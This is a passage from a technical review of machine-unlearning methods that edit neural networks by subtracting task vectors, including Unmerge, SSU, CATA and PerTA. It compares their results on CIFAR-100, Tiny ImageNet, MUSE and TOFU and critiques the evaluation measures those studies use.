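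Dong and colleagues report that the ensemble improves unlearning across several datasets. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the correlation alone, because averaging directly lowers the variance. Like NegMerge, though, the method only addresses variation between runs. If all the runs make the same change and that change harms other tasks, neither voting on signs nor averaging predictions will remove it.

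### Solving for the part to subtract

Tang and colleagues fine-tune no copy at all. Their method, Unmerge, starts from the change that the original training made to each layer's weight matrix,

τ_full = W_full − W_start

Training moves the network's weights away from W_start, which is the pre-trained checkpoint, or zero if the network was trained from scratch. This change combines what the model learned from the forget set with what it learned from the retain set. Unmerge solves for the forget-set part, τ_F, and subtracts λτ_F.

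The method relies on how a training step changes a layer. Let x be the layer's input, which is the list of activations it receives from the previous layer, and let δ be the error signal that training sends back to it. One step of size η changes the weight matrix by −ηδxᵀ. For another input x′, the layer's output then changes by

−ηδ(x · x′)

This is zero if x′ is at right angles to x. So what the layer learned from the forget set should lie along the directions of that set's activations, apart from an error caused by the activations drifting during training.

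Unmerge runs the forget and retain sets through the model and finds a small number of important activation directions for each, in each layer. One variant takes the directions in which the forget activations vary most. The others train simple linear classifiers to separate groups of forget images from the retained images, and use the directions those classifiers find. Let P_F be the projection onto the forget directions and P_R the projection onto the retain directions. For each layer, Unmerge then looks for the τ_F that minimises

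‖(τ_full − τ_F)P_F‖² + ρ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

where ρ and γ are fixed positive numbers.

- The first term is small when the change left after subtraction hardly responds to the forget directions. On its own it would remove everything along them.
- The second term penalises any part of τ_F that acts on the retain directions.
- The third term keeps τ_F small, which limits damage in directions that the retain list leaves out.

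The problem is convex, so it has a single best solution and nothing can run away as it does in gradient ascent. The solution has a simple form. Along a forget direction whose cosine with the retain directions is σ, it removes the share

1 / (1 + γ + ρσ²)

of the original change. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 5, this is 67% for a direction that only the forget set uses (σ = 0) and 15% for one that both sets share fully (σ = 1). Multiplying by λ = 2.5, a value used in some of the experiments, gives 167% and 38%. So the edit removes more than the whole change along the private directions. Tang and colleagues attribute the need for this to information about the forget set outside the few directions they keep.

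The experiments use a numerical solver stopped after 100 steps instead of the exact solution. Stopping early makes little difference for the classifier-based variants. The variance-based variant depends on it when the network was trained from scratch, because the exact solution worked badly in that case.

Tang and colleagues edit only the later layers. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, forget directions overlapped with retain directions by 0.8 to 1.0 on average, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block. Leaving the first 35 or 40 of the 53 convolutional layers unedited raised retain-set and test accuracy by two to five points without reducing forgetting.

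### Results on groups of classes

The main experiments removed groups of related classes. On CIFAR-100, these were trees, aquatic mammals and vehicles, with five classes each. On Tiny ImageNet, one group was ten classes of dogs and cats. Tang and colleagues score each model by a product,

(1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

where each gap is the difference in accuracy from the retrained model, written as a fraction. This "tug-of-war" score is 1 if all three accuracies match. The table covers networks that started from pre-trained weights, and the CIFAR-100 rows are averages over the three groups.

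| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on removed classes | Retain-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Negation | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 | NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmerge | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% | 0.985 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Retrained | 0.0% | 100.0% | 74.5% | 1 |
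| Tiny ImageNet | Negation | 0.3% | 89.7% | 62.6% | 0.789 |
| Tiny ImageNet | NegMerge | 0.9% | 91.6% | 64.3% | 0.816 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Unmerge | 0.0% | 99.9% | 73.6% | 0.990 |

The Unmerge rows show the best of three variants for each dataset, but the weakest variant scored 0.950 and 0.964. The results were much the same on a second Tiny ImageNet group, insects and similar animals. The gap on this group was wider for networks trained from scratch. Negation left 23% accuracy on the removed classes and NegMerge left 26%, while the best Unmerge variant left 0.1%.

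The comparison is somewhat unfair to NegMerge, which had only three vectors to merge instead of the recommended 10 to 30. Unmerge also used the retain set, while negation and NegMerge used only the forget set. When Tang and colleagues solved for the vector without the second and third terms, the edits were poor, and the scores for removing trees from the pre-trained network fell to between 0.48 and 0.81. Restoring only the second term, the penalty on retain directions, brought them back to between 0.93 and 0.98. Unmerge's advantage over negation therefore comes mostly from that penalty.

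An older method also uses both the forget and retain sets, and projects the weights away from forget activations. It scored a strong 0.962 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.819 on Tiny ImageNet, so using retain data isn't enough by itself.

Tang and colleagues point out that the tug-of-war score has a serious weakness. Blocking the outputs for the removed classes, without changing the weights, would match the retrained model on both this score and the membership inference test. They therefore also compared the models' internal features, which blocking outputs can't change. On Tiny ImageNet, Unmerge moved these features closer to the retrained model's. But none of the approximate methods they tested, including Unmerge, fully removed the knowledge, because a simple classifier trained on the features could still identify the removed classes.

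In practice, Unmerge needs the right starting checkpoint and a way to choose λ without a retrained model to compare against. With a different set of pre-trained ResNet-50 weights as the checkpoint, scores for removing trees fell to between 0.06 and 0.47. Using zero in place of the checkpoint was much safer once λ had been retuned. To choose λ for class removal, Tang and colleagues suggest the smallest value that brings accuracy on the forget set to 1% or less. On the trees, this rule picked the best value in five of six cases and came close in the sixth.

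### A first test on a language model

Tang and colleagues also tried Unmerge on a Llama-3.2-3B language model fine-tuned on TOFU's 200 invented authors. The forget set was 400 questions and answers about 20 of them. The edit failed at first because the forget and retain directions overlapped by about 0.9, so the model lost both sets of answers.

It worked after they removed the 1,024 strongest retain directions from the forget activations before choosing the forget directions. The two-weight model used earlier to explain linearised models shows why this helps. Its forget input was (1, 0) and its retain input was (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along the retain input leaves (0.64, −0.48), which points the same way as (1, −0.75), the vector that could be subtracted without harm. With only one forget direction, the original objective could have shortened (1, 0) but not changed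 its direction.

| Model | Forget quality | General usefulness | Probability of the forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.95 |
| Trained without the forget set | 1 | 0.650 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.04 |
| Unmerge | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.20 |

Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the edited model with one trained without the forget set. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference, so Unmerge and RMU both passed, and the gap between 0.131 and 0.094 means little. NPO and gradient difference failed by a wide margin, but both methods and RMU ran at default settings, while Tang and colleagues lightly tuned Unmerge using the retrained model. Tang and colleagues used one model, one forget set and one random seed, and didn't test negation or NegMerge. The result is a promising start, especially since the edit needed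 only 43 seconds of processing and no training.

### Requests with no directions of their own

Unmerge can't remove images chosen at random from all classes, because those images share activation directions with the rest of the data. In a test with 2,500 random CIFAR-100 images, a network trained from scratch still classified at least 97% of them correctly after the edit, compared with 75% for the retrained model. A search over 60 configurations found no better setting, because accuracy on the forget and retain sets fell together. With a pre-trained network, lowering forget-set accuracy to the retrained model's level also lowered retain-set accuracy by 13 points.

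Fine-tuning a copy on the exact images could in principle do better, since the copy can also learn each image's peculiarities. The evidence in *NegMerge* is mixed. With a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the merged vector lowered accuracy to 96.6% on the forget set and 99.2% on the retain set, so it affected the two sets differently. With a random tenth of Tiny ImageNet, the same method left accuracy at 71.9% on the forget set and 76.0% on the retain set. The retrained model had 63.6% and 100%, so most of the damage was to accuracy on images the model was supposed to retain.

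Tang and colleagues propose a score that an engineer can compute before making any edit:

S = (share of the forget activations' variance that the chosen directions capture) × (1 − average overlap with the retain directions)

With a network trained from scratch, the directions captured 0.438 of the variance for the trees and had an overlap of 0.611, so S = 0.438 × (1 − 0.611) = 0.17. For the random images, they captured 0.421 of the variance and had an overlap of 0.832, so S = 0.07. The pre-trained network gave the same two scores.

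A fixed threshold doesn't carry over to other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, S was between 0.07 and 0.10 for groups of classes that Unmerge removed well. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest dividing S by the score of a random subset of the same size from the same dataset, which gives 2.4 to 2.5 for the trees. They didn't compute this ratio for Tiny ImageNet. On the language model the ratio was misleading, because it was 2.8 to 3.4 for the first set of directions even though the model lost both sets of answers together with that set.

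An edit can also score high without matching the request. In the test on half of the images in each tree class, the edit could not separate the two halves, yet S was 0.17, the same as for the whole classes. Accuracy fell to about 72% on both halves and to about 45% on new pictures of trees, while the retrained model's accuracy on those new pictures was 66%.

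## Books and news: comparison with optimisation methods and repeated deletion requests

A book, like a set of randomly chosen images, shares most of its features with data the model should keep. The MUSE benchmark tests unlearning on this kind of material. Lee and colleagues built its News collection from BBC articles published after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. In the Books collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter series, at 1.1 million tokens, and the retain set is the series' fan wiki.

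### Six criteria

The first three criteria below reflect what an author or publisher would want, and the other three what a developer would want.

- Verbatim recall: the model continues a passage from the forget set, and ROUGE-L compares the result with the real continuation.
- Factual recall: the model answers questions that GPT-4 wrote about the forget set, and ROUGE-L compares its answers with the right ones.
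- Privacy leakage: a membership inference attack tries to tell forget-set passages from similar passages the model never saw.
- Retained utility: the model answers questions about the retain set.
- Scalability: utility should hold up as the forget set grows.
- Sustainability: utility should hold up over several requests in a row.

The privacy score is

100 × (A_edited − A_retrained) / A_retrained

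where A is the chance that a forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than an unseen one. For News, A was about 0 before unlearning, because the model always found the forget set more familiar, and 0.47 for the retrained model. The original model therefore scores about −100. A large positive score means that forgotten text now looks stranger than text the model never saw.

The starting models were LLaMA-2-7B for News and ICLM-7B for Books, each fine-tuned for five passes. Gradient ascent and NPO ran alone and with two additions. One trains on the retain set at the same time, and the other keeps the model's outputs on that set close to the original ones. The last row of each table covers Who's Harry Potter, a method that subtracts output probabilities instead of weights.

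| News | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Privacy | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Ascent, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Ascent, output matching | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
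| NPO, output matching | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Output subtraction | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

| Books | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Privacy | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −25.0 | 0 |
| Ascent, retain training | 0 | 0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
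| Ascent, output matching | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | −24.3 | 0 |
| NPO, retain training | 0 | 0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO, output matching | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Negation | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Output subtraction | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

Negation retained the most utility on both collections because it removed almost nothing. The edited model still reproduced Harry Potter nearly perfectly, and the privacy attack worked exactly as well as before. The only sizeable change was a seven-point drop in factual recall on Books, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after negation overlap. The paper's introduction says that task vectors are "especially effective" at removing memorised text and that they sharply reduce utility, but its results support neither claim.

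The optimisation-based methods did make the model forget, but they weren't very selective either. Of the six versions, NPO with output matching kept the most utility, and it brought verbatim recall close to the retrained model's. On both collections, it lost about one point of utility for every 1.5 points of factual recall it removed. Plain gradient ascent came closest to a clean privacy score on News, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything.

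### Why the baseline barely moved

Lee and colleagues measured their task vector from the finished model, which already reproduced the Harry Potter books almost word for word, so ten more passes through them could add little. This explanation fits News less well, because a model with a verbatim score of 58.4 can still memorise much more of the text. Plain negation had also worked well on GPT-Neo, which likewise reproduced only some of its test passages.

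Output subtraction also suggests that the extra training was not useless. It used a copy made by the same ten passes, but combined the two models' probabilities for the next token:

p_new = p_full − α(p_reinforced − p_full)

This brought verbatim recall down to 19.7 on News and 18.0 on Books, close to the retrained model's scores. The copy must therefore have contained useful information about the forget set that the weight subtraction did not use.

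The strength of the edit may be part of the reason. The paper's appendix lists a strength of α = 2⁹, or 512, for both collections, but its formula for negation has no scaling coefficient, and Lee and colleagues don't explain how α enters it. Multiplying the vector by 512 would probably damage the model badly, yet the edited model was almost intact. They also chose each method's strength by comparing the edited model's utility with the retrained model's. On News the original model was only 0.2 points above that level, so applying the rule strictly would favour an edit that did almost nothing. Without scores at other strengths, or from the earlier checkpoint that Rezaei and colleagues used, the result is a poor guide to what negation could have removed.

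MUSE reports no scalability or sustainability results for negation. It tested scalability by enlarging the News forget set to 3.3 million tokens, and sustainability by removing the set in four successive parts. Utility fell in both tests, but the published curves cover only gradient ascent, NPO and their variants.

### Later comparisons

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes a common software framework for MUSE and two other benchmarks. The framework includes nine unlearning methods, but not negation, so it doesn't provide a newer comparison between negation and the other methods. Of the eight methods the paper ranks, a simplified version of NPO did best.

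Dorna and colleagues' work still helps in reading the MUSE tables because they also tested the measures. They trained 30 small language models on the facts in a forget set and 30 on similar text without those facts, then checked whether each measure could tell the two groups apart. In about 79% of pairs, ROUGE gave the higher score to the model that knew the facts. When they trained unlearned models on the forget set again, many recovered the knowledge faster than a retrained model acquired it, so the earlier low scores had overstated the forgetting. A low ROUGE score for NPO or gradient ascent is therefore weaker evidence of removal than the tables suggest, though the figures may differ for novels and news because the tests used invented biographies.

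SemEval, an annual competition in language processing, included a 2025 task on removing sensitive content from language models. The second-placed entry, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), uses arithmetic on weights to merge a model that forgot too much with one that forgot too little. The team merged them because it found it hard, and sometimes impossible, to choose training settings that did well on every measure at once. The method combines two models that have already undergone unlearning and subtracts nothing, so its score doesn't show how well negation works.

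Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that forgetting whole texts does so much damage because most words in a forget set are ordinary ones that the retain set also contains. On invented biographies, NPO lowered a utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. When they restricted the forgetting to words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted, the loss on the ordinary words still rose, so they had to add a second loss that kept training the model on them. A task vector trained on whole passages has the same weakness, as the toxic-text experiments showed.

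### Ten books, one after another

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested negation on a series of deletion requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass on ten out-of-copyright books, including *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, then removed the books one at a time. They removed only six books from a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, because several methods had ruined it by then.

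Plain negation repeats the same edit on whatever model the last request left behind:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − (θ_ft,t − θ_{t−1})

Here θ_ft,t is the previous model after fine-tuning on the new book. Dou and colleagues blame the resulting damage on uncontrolled drift in the weights. Some drift would build up even if every vector did the same small amount of harm, but measuring each vector from an already damaged model can make the damage worse.

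Take a single weight that matters for English in general, and suppose its best value is 0. Earlier edits have pushed it to w. The next book is also in English, so fine-tuning on it repairs part of the damage and moves the weight back to (1 − r)w, where r is the share repaired. The task vector's entry for this weight is −rw. Subtracting it gives

w − (−rw) = (1 + r)w

so the edit reverses the repair and adds the same amount of new damage. If each round of fine-tuning repaired half the damage, ten requests would multiply the original error by about 58. Measuring every vector from the undamaged model would avoid this, because there would be nothing to repair.

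The results are compatible with this account. On Llama, Dou and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after the fifth request, which should have made the later vectors much shorter. Plain negation still lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 48.9% to 31.2% at the sixth request and to zero at the ninth. On Mistral, they made the same cut after the third request, and the score fell from 55.8% to zero at the fifth.

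#### Random continuations and a mask

Their own method, Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), changes how the copy trains and keeps the subtraction at λ = 1. It needs no retain set. The training loss is

L = L_book + 0.5 L_random

The first term is ordinary training on 200-token pieces of the book, in which the model learns to continue the first half of each piece with the second. The random term pairs a first half with the second half of a different piece. SKU, the earlier method for harmful answers, mixed up answers in the same way.

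SSU also limits its updates to the weights for which this loss has a large gradient, with a threshold one standard deviation from the mean. These should be the weights most relevant to the book.

The table shows Llama's MMLU scores in per cent. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation quality out of 10. Llama started at 66.2% on MMLU and 8.2 on MT-Bench.

| Method | After 1 request | After 5 | After 8 | After 10 | MT-Bench after 10 |
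|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain negation | 66.2 | 48.9 | 35.2 | 0 | 3.9 |
| SSU | 66.3 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 8.0 |
| NPO | 66.0 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 8.0 |
| Gradient difference | 65.4 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.2 | 31.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 7.4 |

One subtraction did no measurable harm to the MMLU score, but after eight requests plain negation had lost nearly half of it. A test with a single request would not have revealed this damage. Nor would a test of conversation alone, since plain negation still scored 7.9 on MT-Bench after eight requests. Gradient difference, by contrast, kept a fairly stable MMLU score but became much worse at conversation.

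SSU preserved far more ability than plain negation for about the same measured forgetting. Over the first eight requests, the average ROUGE-L score on the book just removed was 0.156 without unlearning, 0.147 after plain negation and 0.146 after SSU. These differences are tiny, but the scores were low to begin with. Before any unlearning, the ten books scored between 0.146 and 0.179, compared with 0.138 for books outside the forget set. One pass of fine-tuning had evidently not made the model recite much, so the experiment gives much evidence about accumulated damage and little about removing memorised text.

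Mistral showed more measurable forgetting, but plain negation wasn't selective. By the fourth request, it had lowered the score on the current book by 0.039 and the score on unrelated books by 0.030, while SSU had lowered them by 0.017 and 0.005. NPO preserved Mistral's general abilities about as well as SSU did, but its scores on the books it was meant to forget stayed close to the original model's.

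When Dou and colleagues removed the mask, MMLU and MT-Bench scores fell faster with each request. When they removed the random continuations, the model forgot less and kept slightly more general ability. The mask therefore seems to provide most of the stability. It's less clear whether the choice of weights matters, since any mask that freezes most of the model also shortens the task vector. TaLoS got good results on images with nearly the opposite choice, training the weights that affect the outputs least. A comparison with a random mask of the same size would have helped show whether the stability comes from the choice of weights or from the shorter task vector.

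*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* takes a similar approach to successive requests, with a mask that changes during training.

Knowledge of removed books could also return. The score for an individual book sometimes rose again while the model was forgetting later ones, and this happened to some degree with every unlearning method in the study, including SSU. Dou and colleagues point to earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data restored supposedly forgotten knowledge, and each new deletion request requires that kind of training.

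### Keeping one vector for each request

*CATA*, from May 2026, is designed to stop earlier knowledge from returning. It builds a new edited model from the original after every request.

1. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model θ_0 on the new forget set and compute the task vector.
2. Keep the largest entries and set the others to zero. The trimming ratio in the experiments is 0.3.
3. Store the trimmed vector with those from all earlier requests.
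4. For each weight, add up the stored entries. The sign of the total decides the direction, and entries with the opposite sign drop out.
5. Average the entries that remain and subtract λ times the result from θ_0, with λ = 0.7.

Suppose three requests have entries of 0.04, 0.03 and −0.02 for the same weight. Their total is positive, so the rule drops the negative entry and averages the other two, giving 0.035. A plain average of all three would be about 0.017. The rule is more lenient than the one in *NegMerge*, which requires all runs for a single request to agree on the sign. The rule closely follows TIES-Merging, which had done poorly on single requests.

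Because every vector starts from θ_0, the compounding in the one-weight example can't occur. The final model also doesn't depend on the order of the requests, and a developer could undo a request by deleting its vector. But the developer has to keep the original model, which still contains everything people asked to have removed, so the method would be poorly suited to complying with a legal demand for erasure.

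The paper's four vision-language models are all versions of CLIP, and none of them generates text. In the main test, the smallest transformer version forgot five ImageNet classes one at a time. After the last request, its accuracy on those classes had fallen from 64, 24, 32, 22 and 90% to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2%. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 59.4% to 54.3%, compared with 44.0% after gradient ascent.

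Forgetting was slightly less stable in the larger ViT-L/14. Accuracy on the fourth class dropped to zero, then rose to 8% after the fifth request. Accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 71.7% to 70.2%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 6.0%.

With a single request, CATA has nothing to vote on and is just negation with a trimmed vector, so the paper's one-request test directly compares negation with other methods. On RN101, a convolutional version of CLIP, negation lowered accuracy on the target from 80% to zero and on the retained classes from 54.7% to 53.1%. Gradient ascent left accuracy at 32% on the target and only 38.8% on the retained classes. A specialised method for CLIP came much closer to negation's results, with 2% on the target and 50.8% on the retained classes.

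#### Conflict or dilution

The paper compares the sign rule with a plain average of the stored vectors to show that the rule matters. With the average, accuracy on the first class rose back to 16% by the fifth request, and accuracy on the fifth class was still 34% immediately after its removal. The paper attributes this to entries of opposite sign cancelling each other.

The comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that averaging dilutes the vectors. An average divides each vector by the number of requests, so after five requests each one acts at a fifth of its original strength. CATA divides only by the number of entries that survive, so an entry from a single request keeps its full strength. The weak removal of the fifth class is what one would expect from dilution alone. Summing the vectors, or raising λ as requests arrive, would have been a better control.

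The sign rule may also be less suitable for books than for image classes. Entries that have the same sign across many requests reflect what the forget sets have in common. For ten novels, that includes grammar and vocabulary that the developer wants to keep. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* treats the shared part of its vectors as general skill and does not subtract it, whereas CATA would. Averaging would at least limit that part to roughly the strength of one vector, while repeated subtraction lets it grow with every request.

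## Fictitious authors: weighting each parameter of the vector

Short biographies that follow one template have even more in common than ten novels do, so they are a hard test of whether negation can remove some documents and spare similar ones. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built such a test from 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all, based on preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year and genre. No other text mentions these people, so a model can learn about them only from the pairs. The three tasks are to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

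### How TOFU scores an edit

Forget quality measures how closely the edited model resembles the retrained one on the forget set. It starts from a truth ratio for each question:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The wrong answers keep the sentence and change the fact, for example by putting "Romance" where the right answer has "Historical Fiction". The right answer is a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' distributions of R, and its p-value is the forget quality, which should be above 0.05. Cai and colleagues report the base-10 logarithm of this value, so a perfect match scores 0 and the threshold is about −1.3.

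The score falls whenever the two models differ, so a ruined model can score worse than one that has forgotten nothing. It also depends on the number of questions. The unedited Llama-3.2-1B model scores −2.2 on the 40 questions of the 1% task and −21.4 on the 400 questions of the 10% task, although it knows both sets about equally well. An average over the three tasks therefore mostly reflects the largest one. Rezaei and colleagues found the measure so sensitive that they moved it to an appendix.

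In the benchmark, model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so one score near zero pulls it down sharply. The scores are probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and world facts.

Extraction strength measures word-for-word memory. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it can complete the other 15 exactly, it scores 0.75 on that answer. A good edit lowers this score on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. Dorna and colleagues added the measure to TOFU and found it among the most reliable of those they tested.

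### Where the edit and the retained authors conflict

Cai and colleagues measure the task vector from the checkpoint before any TOFU training and subtract it at λ = 1. To first order, this changes the loss on the retained authors by

−Σ τ_i g_i

where τ_i is the vector's entry for weight i and g_i is the gradient of the retain-set loss for that weight. The edit does harm wherever τ_i and g_i have opposite signs. On the 1% task, Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 largest entries of the negated vector and found that most of them pushed the weight in the direction that raises the retain-set loss.

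Thirty entries are a tiny sample from a model with about a billion weights, but the result is unsurprising. A copy trained on two invented authors also learns how to answer questions about invented authors in general, and answers about the other 198 depend on the same skill.

A smaller λ shrinks every entry of the vector by the same proportion, whether or not that entry harms the model's knowledge of the retained authors. Cai and colleagues found that the relation between the vector and the retain gradient varies widely from weight to weight. They conclude that no single λ can correct the conflict and that each weight needs its own coefficient.

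### One coefficient for each weight

Their method, per-parameter task arithmetic or PerTA, adds one step to ordinary negation. After making the task vector, the engineer computes the gradient of the loss at the early checkpoint, once on the forget set (g_f) and once on the retain set (g_r). Each weight then gets a coefficient between 0 and 1, for which there are two formulas:

PerTA-grad: w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

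PerTA-fisher: w = g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²)

A tiny constant in each formula prevents division by zero. The edit subtracts w_i τ_i from each weight instead of λτ_i.

If a weight is 0.50 in the full model and its entry in the task vector is 0.04, plain negation moves it to 0.46. If its gradient is 0.03 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set, PerTA-grad gives a coefficient of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75 and moves the weight to 0.47. PerTA-fisher squares the gradients, which gives 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0001) = 0.9 and moves the weight to 0.464. With the two gradients swapped, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.1, and the weight moves to 0.49 and 0.496 respectively. Squaring pushes the coefficients towards 0 or 1, but both formulas give 0.5 when the gradients are equal.

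The formulas don't quite address the diagnosed problem, which was a conflict of direction, because both discard the sign of the gradient. They shrink an entry whose subtraction would help the retained authors just as much as one whose subtraction would harm them.

The second formula, PerTA-fisher, also doesn't match its name as printed. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's probabilities are to each weight, and its usual estimate averages the squared gradients of individual examples. The printed formula squares the average gradient instead. If two retained answers have gradients of +0.02 and −0.02 for some weight, the average is zero, and the formula treats the weight as irrelevant to retention although it matters for both answers. Such cancellation is probably more common in the retain set, which covers at least 180 authors.

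### Results on the invented authors

The table gives Llama-3.2-1B's average scores over the three tasks. The row for λ = 0.5 averages scores from the ablation tests on the same tasks.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.808 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
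| Gradient ascent | −81.114 | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.244 |
| Gradient difference | −8.720 | 0.491 | 0.112 | 0.295 |
| NPO with retain loss | −3.528 | 0.493 | 0.122 | 0.316 |
| Negation, λ = 1 | −6.174 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Negation, λ = 0.5 | −1.820 | 0.565 | 0.096 | 0.439 |
| PerTA-grad | −0.686 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| PerTA-fisher | −0.867 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

PerTA-grad came closest to the retrained model on the forget set and stayed above the −1.3 threshold on all three tasks. Plain negation at λ = 1 stayed above it only on the 1% task, and NPO with a retain loss never did.

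Even so, the edit destroyed much of what the model should have kept. PerTA-grad's extraction strength on the retained authors was half that of the retrained model. On the 10% task it was 0.266, compared with 0.746. Most of this loss doesn't show in the utility score, because six of its nine numbers concern real authors and world facts, which even plain negation preserves well. Extraction strength may overstate the loss, since a model that can still state a fact, but in different words, scores low.

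Plain negation did more harm when more authors were removed. The model's extraction strength on the retained authors was 0.358 after removing two authors, 0.148 after ten and 0.114 after twenty. Cai and colleagues trained the copy for 20 passes in every case, so a larger forget set meant more training steps and probably a longer vector, and they did not reduce λ to compensate.

For the smallest request, optimisation-based methods protected the retained authors better. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.656 for extraction strength on those authors, compared with 0.551 for PerTA-grad. But NPO also left more of the answers it was meant to remove, scoring 0.174 on the forget set compared with 0.075 for PerTA-grad. On the larger requests, PerTA was better on both measures.

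These baselines could have been stronger. All the optimisation-based methods trained for ten passes at the same learning rate, which is long enough for gradient ascent to ruin a model. The comparison also leaves out RMU, which Tang and colleagues tested on the 10% task with Llama-3.2-3B. Their scores for the unedited and retrained models match those of Cai and colleagues, and RMU's forget quality converts to −1.03 on the logarithmic scale. PerTA-grad scored −1.708, so it matched the retrained model less closely than RMU did, but it preserved slightly more utility (0.649 against 0.633).

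#### Larger models and news articles

With Llama-3.2-3B, PerTA-grad averaged −0.669 for forget quality, 0.664 for utility and 0.563 for the retained authors' extraction strength. Plain negation averaged −5.284, 0.612 and 0.304. PerTA-grad's extraction strength was about 63% of the retrained model's 0.887, compared with 50% in the smaller model.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model kept far more, scoring 0.882 on the 5% task against 0.992 for the retrained model, but it also forgot less. Its extraction strength on the forget set was 0.164, more than twice the retrained model's 0.074, and its forget quality of −4.5 was well below the threshold. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5, the edit removed about half of the extraction strength on the retained authors, and forget quality still fell below the threshold.

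Plain negation had barely changed the model in the MUSE benchmark's original test on its News collection, but in Cai and colleagues' version it cut the score for questions about retained articles from 55.5 to 2.3. PerTA-fisher kept that score at 46.4 and brought verbatim recall of the forgotten articles down to 19.1, close to the retrained model's 20.2. Cai and colleagues measured the vector from the pre-trained model and trained the copy at ten times the learning rate they used for TOFU, so their vector was probably much longer.

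A model can still give a false answer after a successful edit on this benchmark. When asked to name a tour guide in Rome who had spoken to the BBC, the PerTA models gave an invented name and age. Cai and colleagues count this as success because a retrained model may also make up an answer. A developer who wants the model to admit that it doesn't know would need more than this edit.

### How much of the gain a smaller λ provides

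Much of PerTA's advantage over plain negation comes from making the edit weaker. Halving the task vector (λ = 0.5) restored more of the retained authors' extraction strength than either version of PerTA and gave slightly higher utility. It also achieved about 80% of PerTA-grad's improvement in average forget quality. PerTA does make the forgetting more complete. The halved vector met the forget-quality threshold only on the 5% task, and only barely.

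Cai and colleagues tried other constants on the two larger tasks. They report that a well-chosen constant gives reasonable results but PerTA does better, and that forget quality changes sharply with the constant. Engineers have tuned λ since the first negation experiments, so a tuned constant is the fairer baseline. PerTA's practical benefit is that it gets good results without this tuning.

Another variant sets each coefficient to

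exp(|g_f|) / (exp(|g_f|) + exp(|g_r|))

and Cai and colleagues call it a successful design. Its scores are almost identical to those for λ = 0.5. On the 10% task, for example, forget quality was −2.679 with this formula and −2.757 with the constant. The likely reason is that gradients for single weights are far below 1, so both exponentials are close to 1 and nearly every coefficient is close to 0.5.

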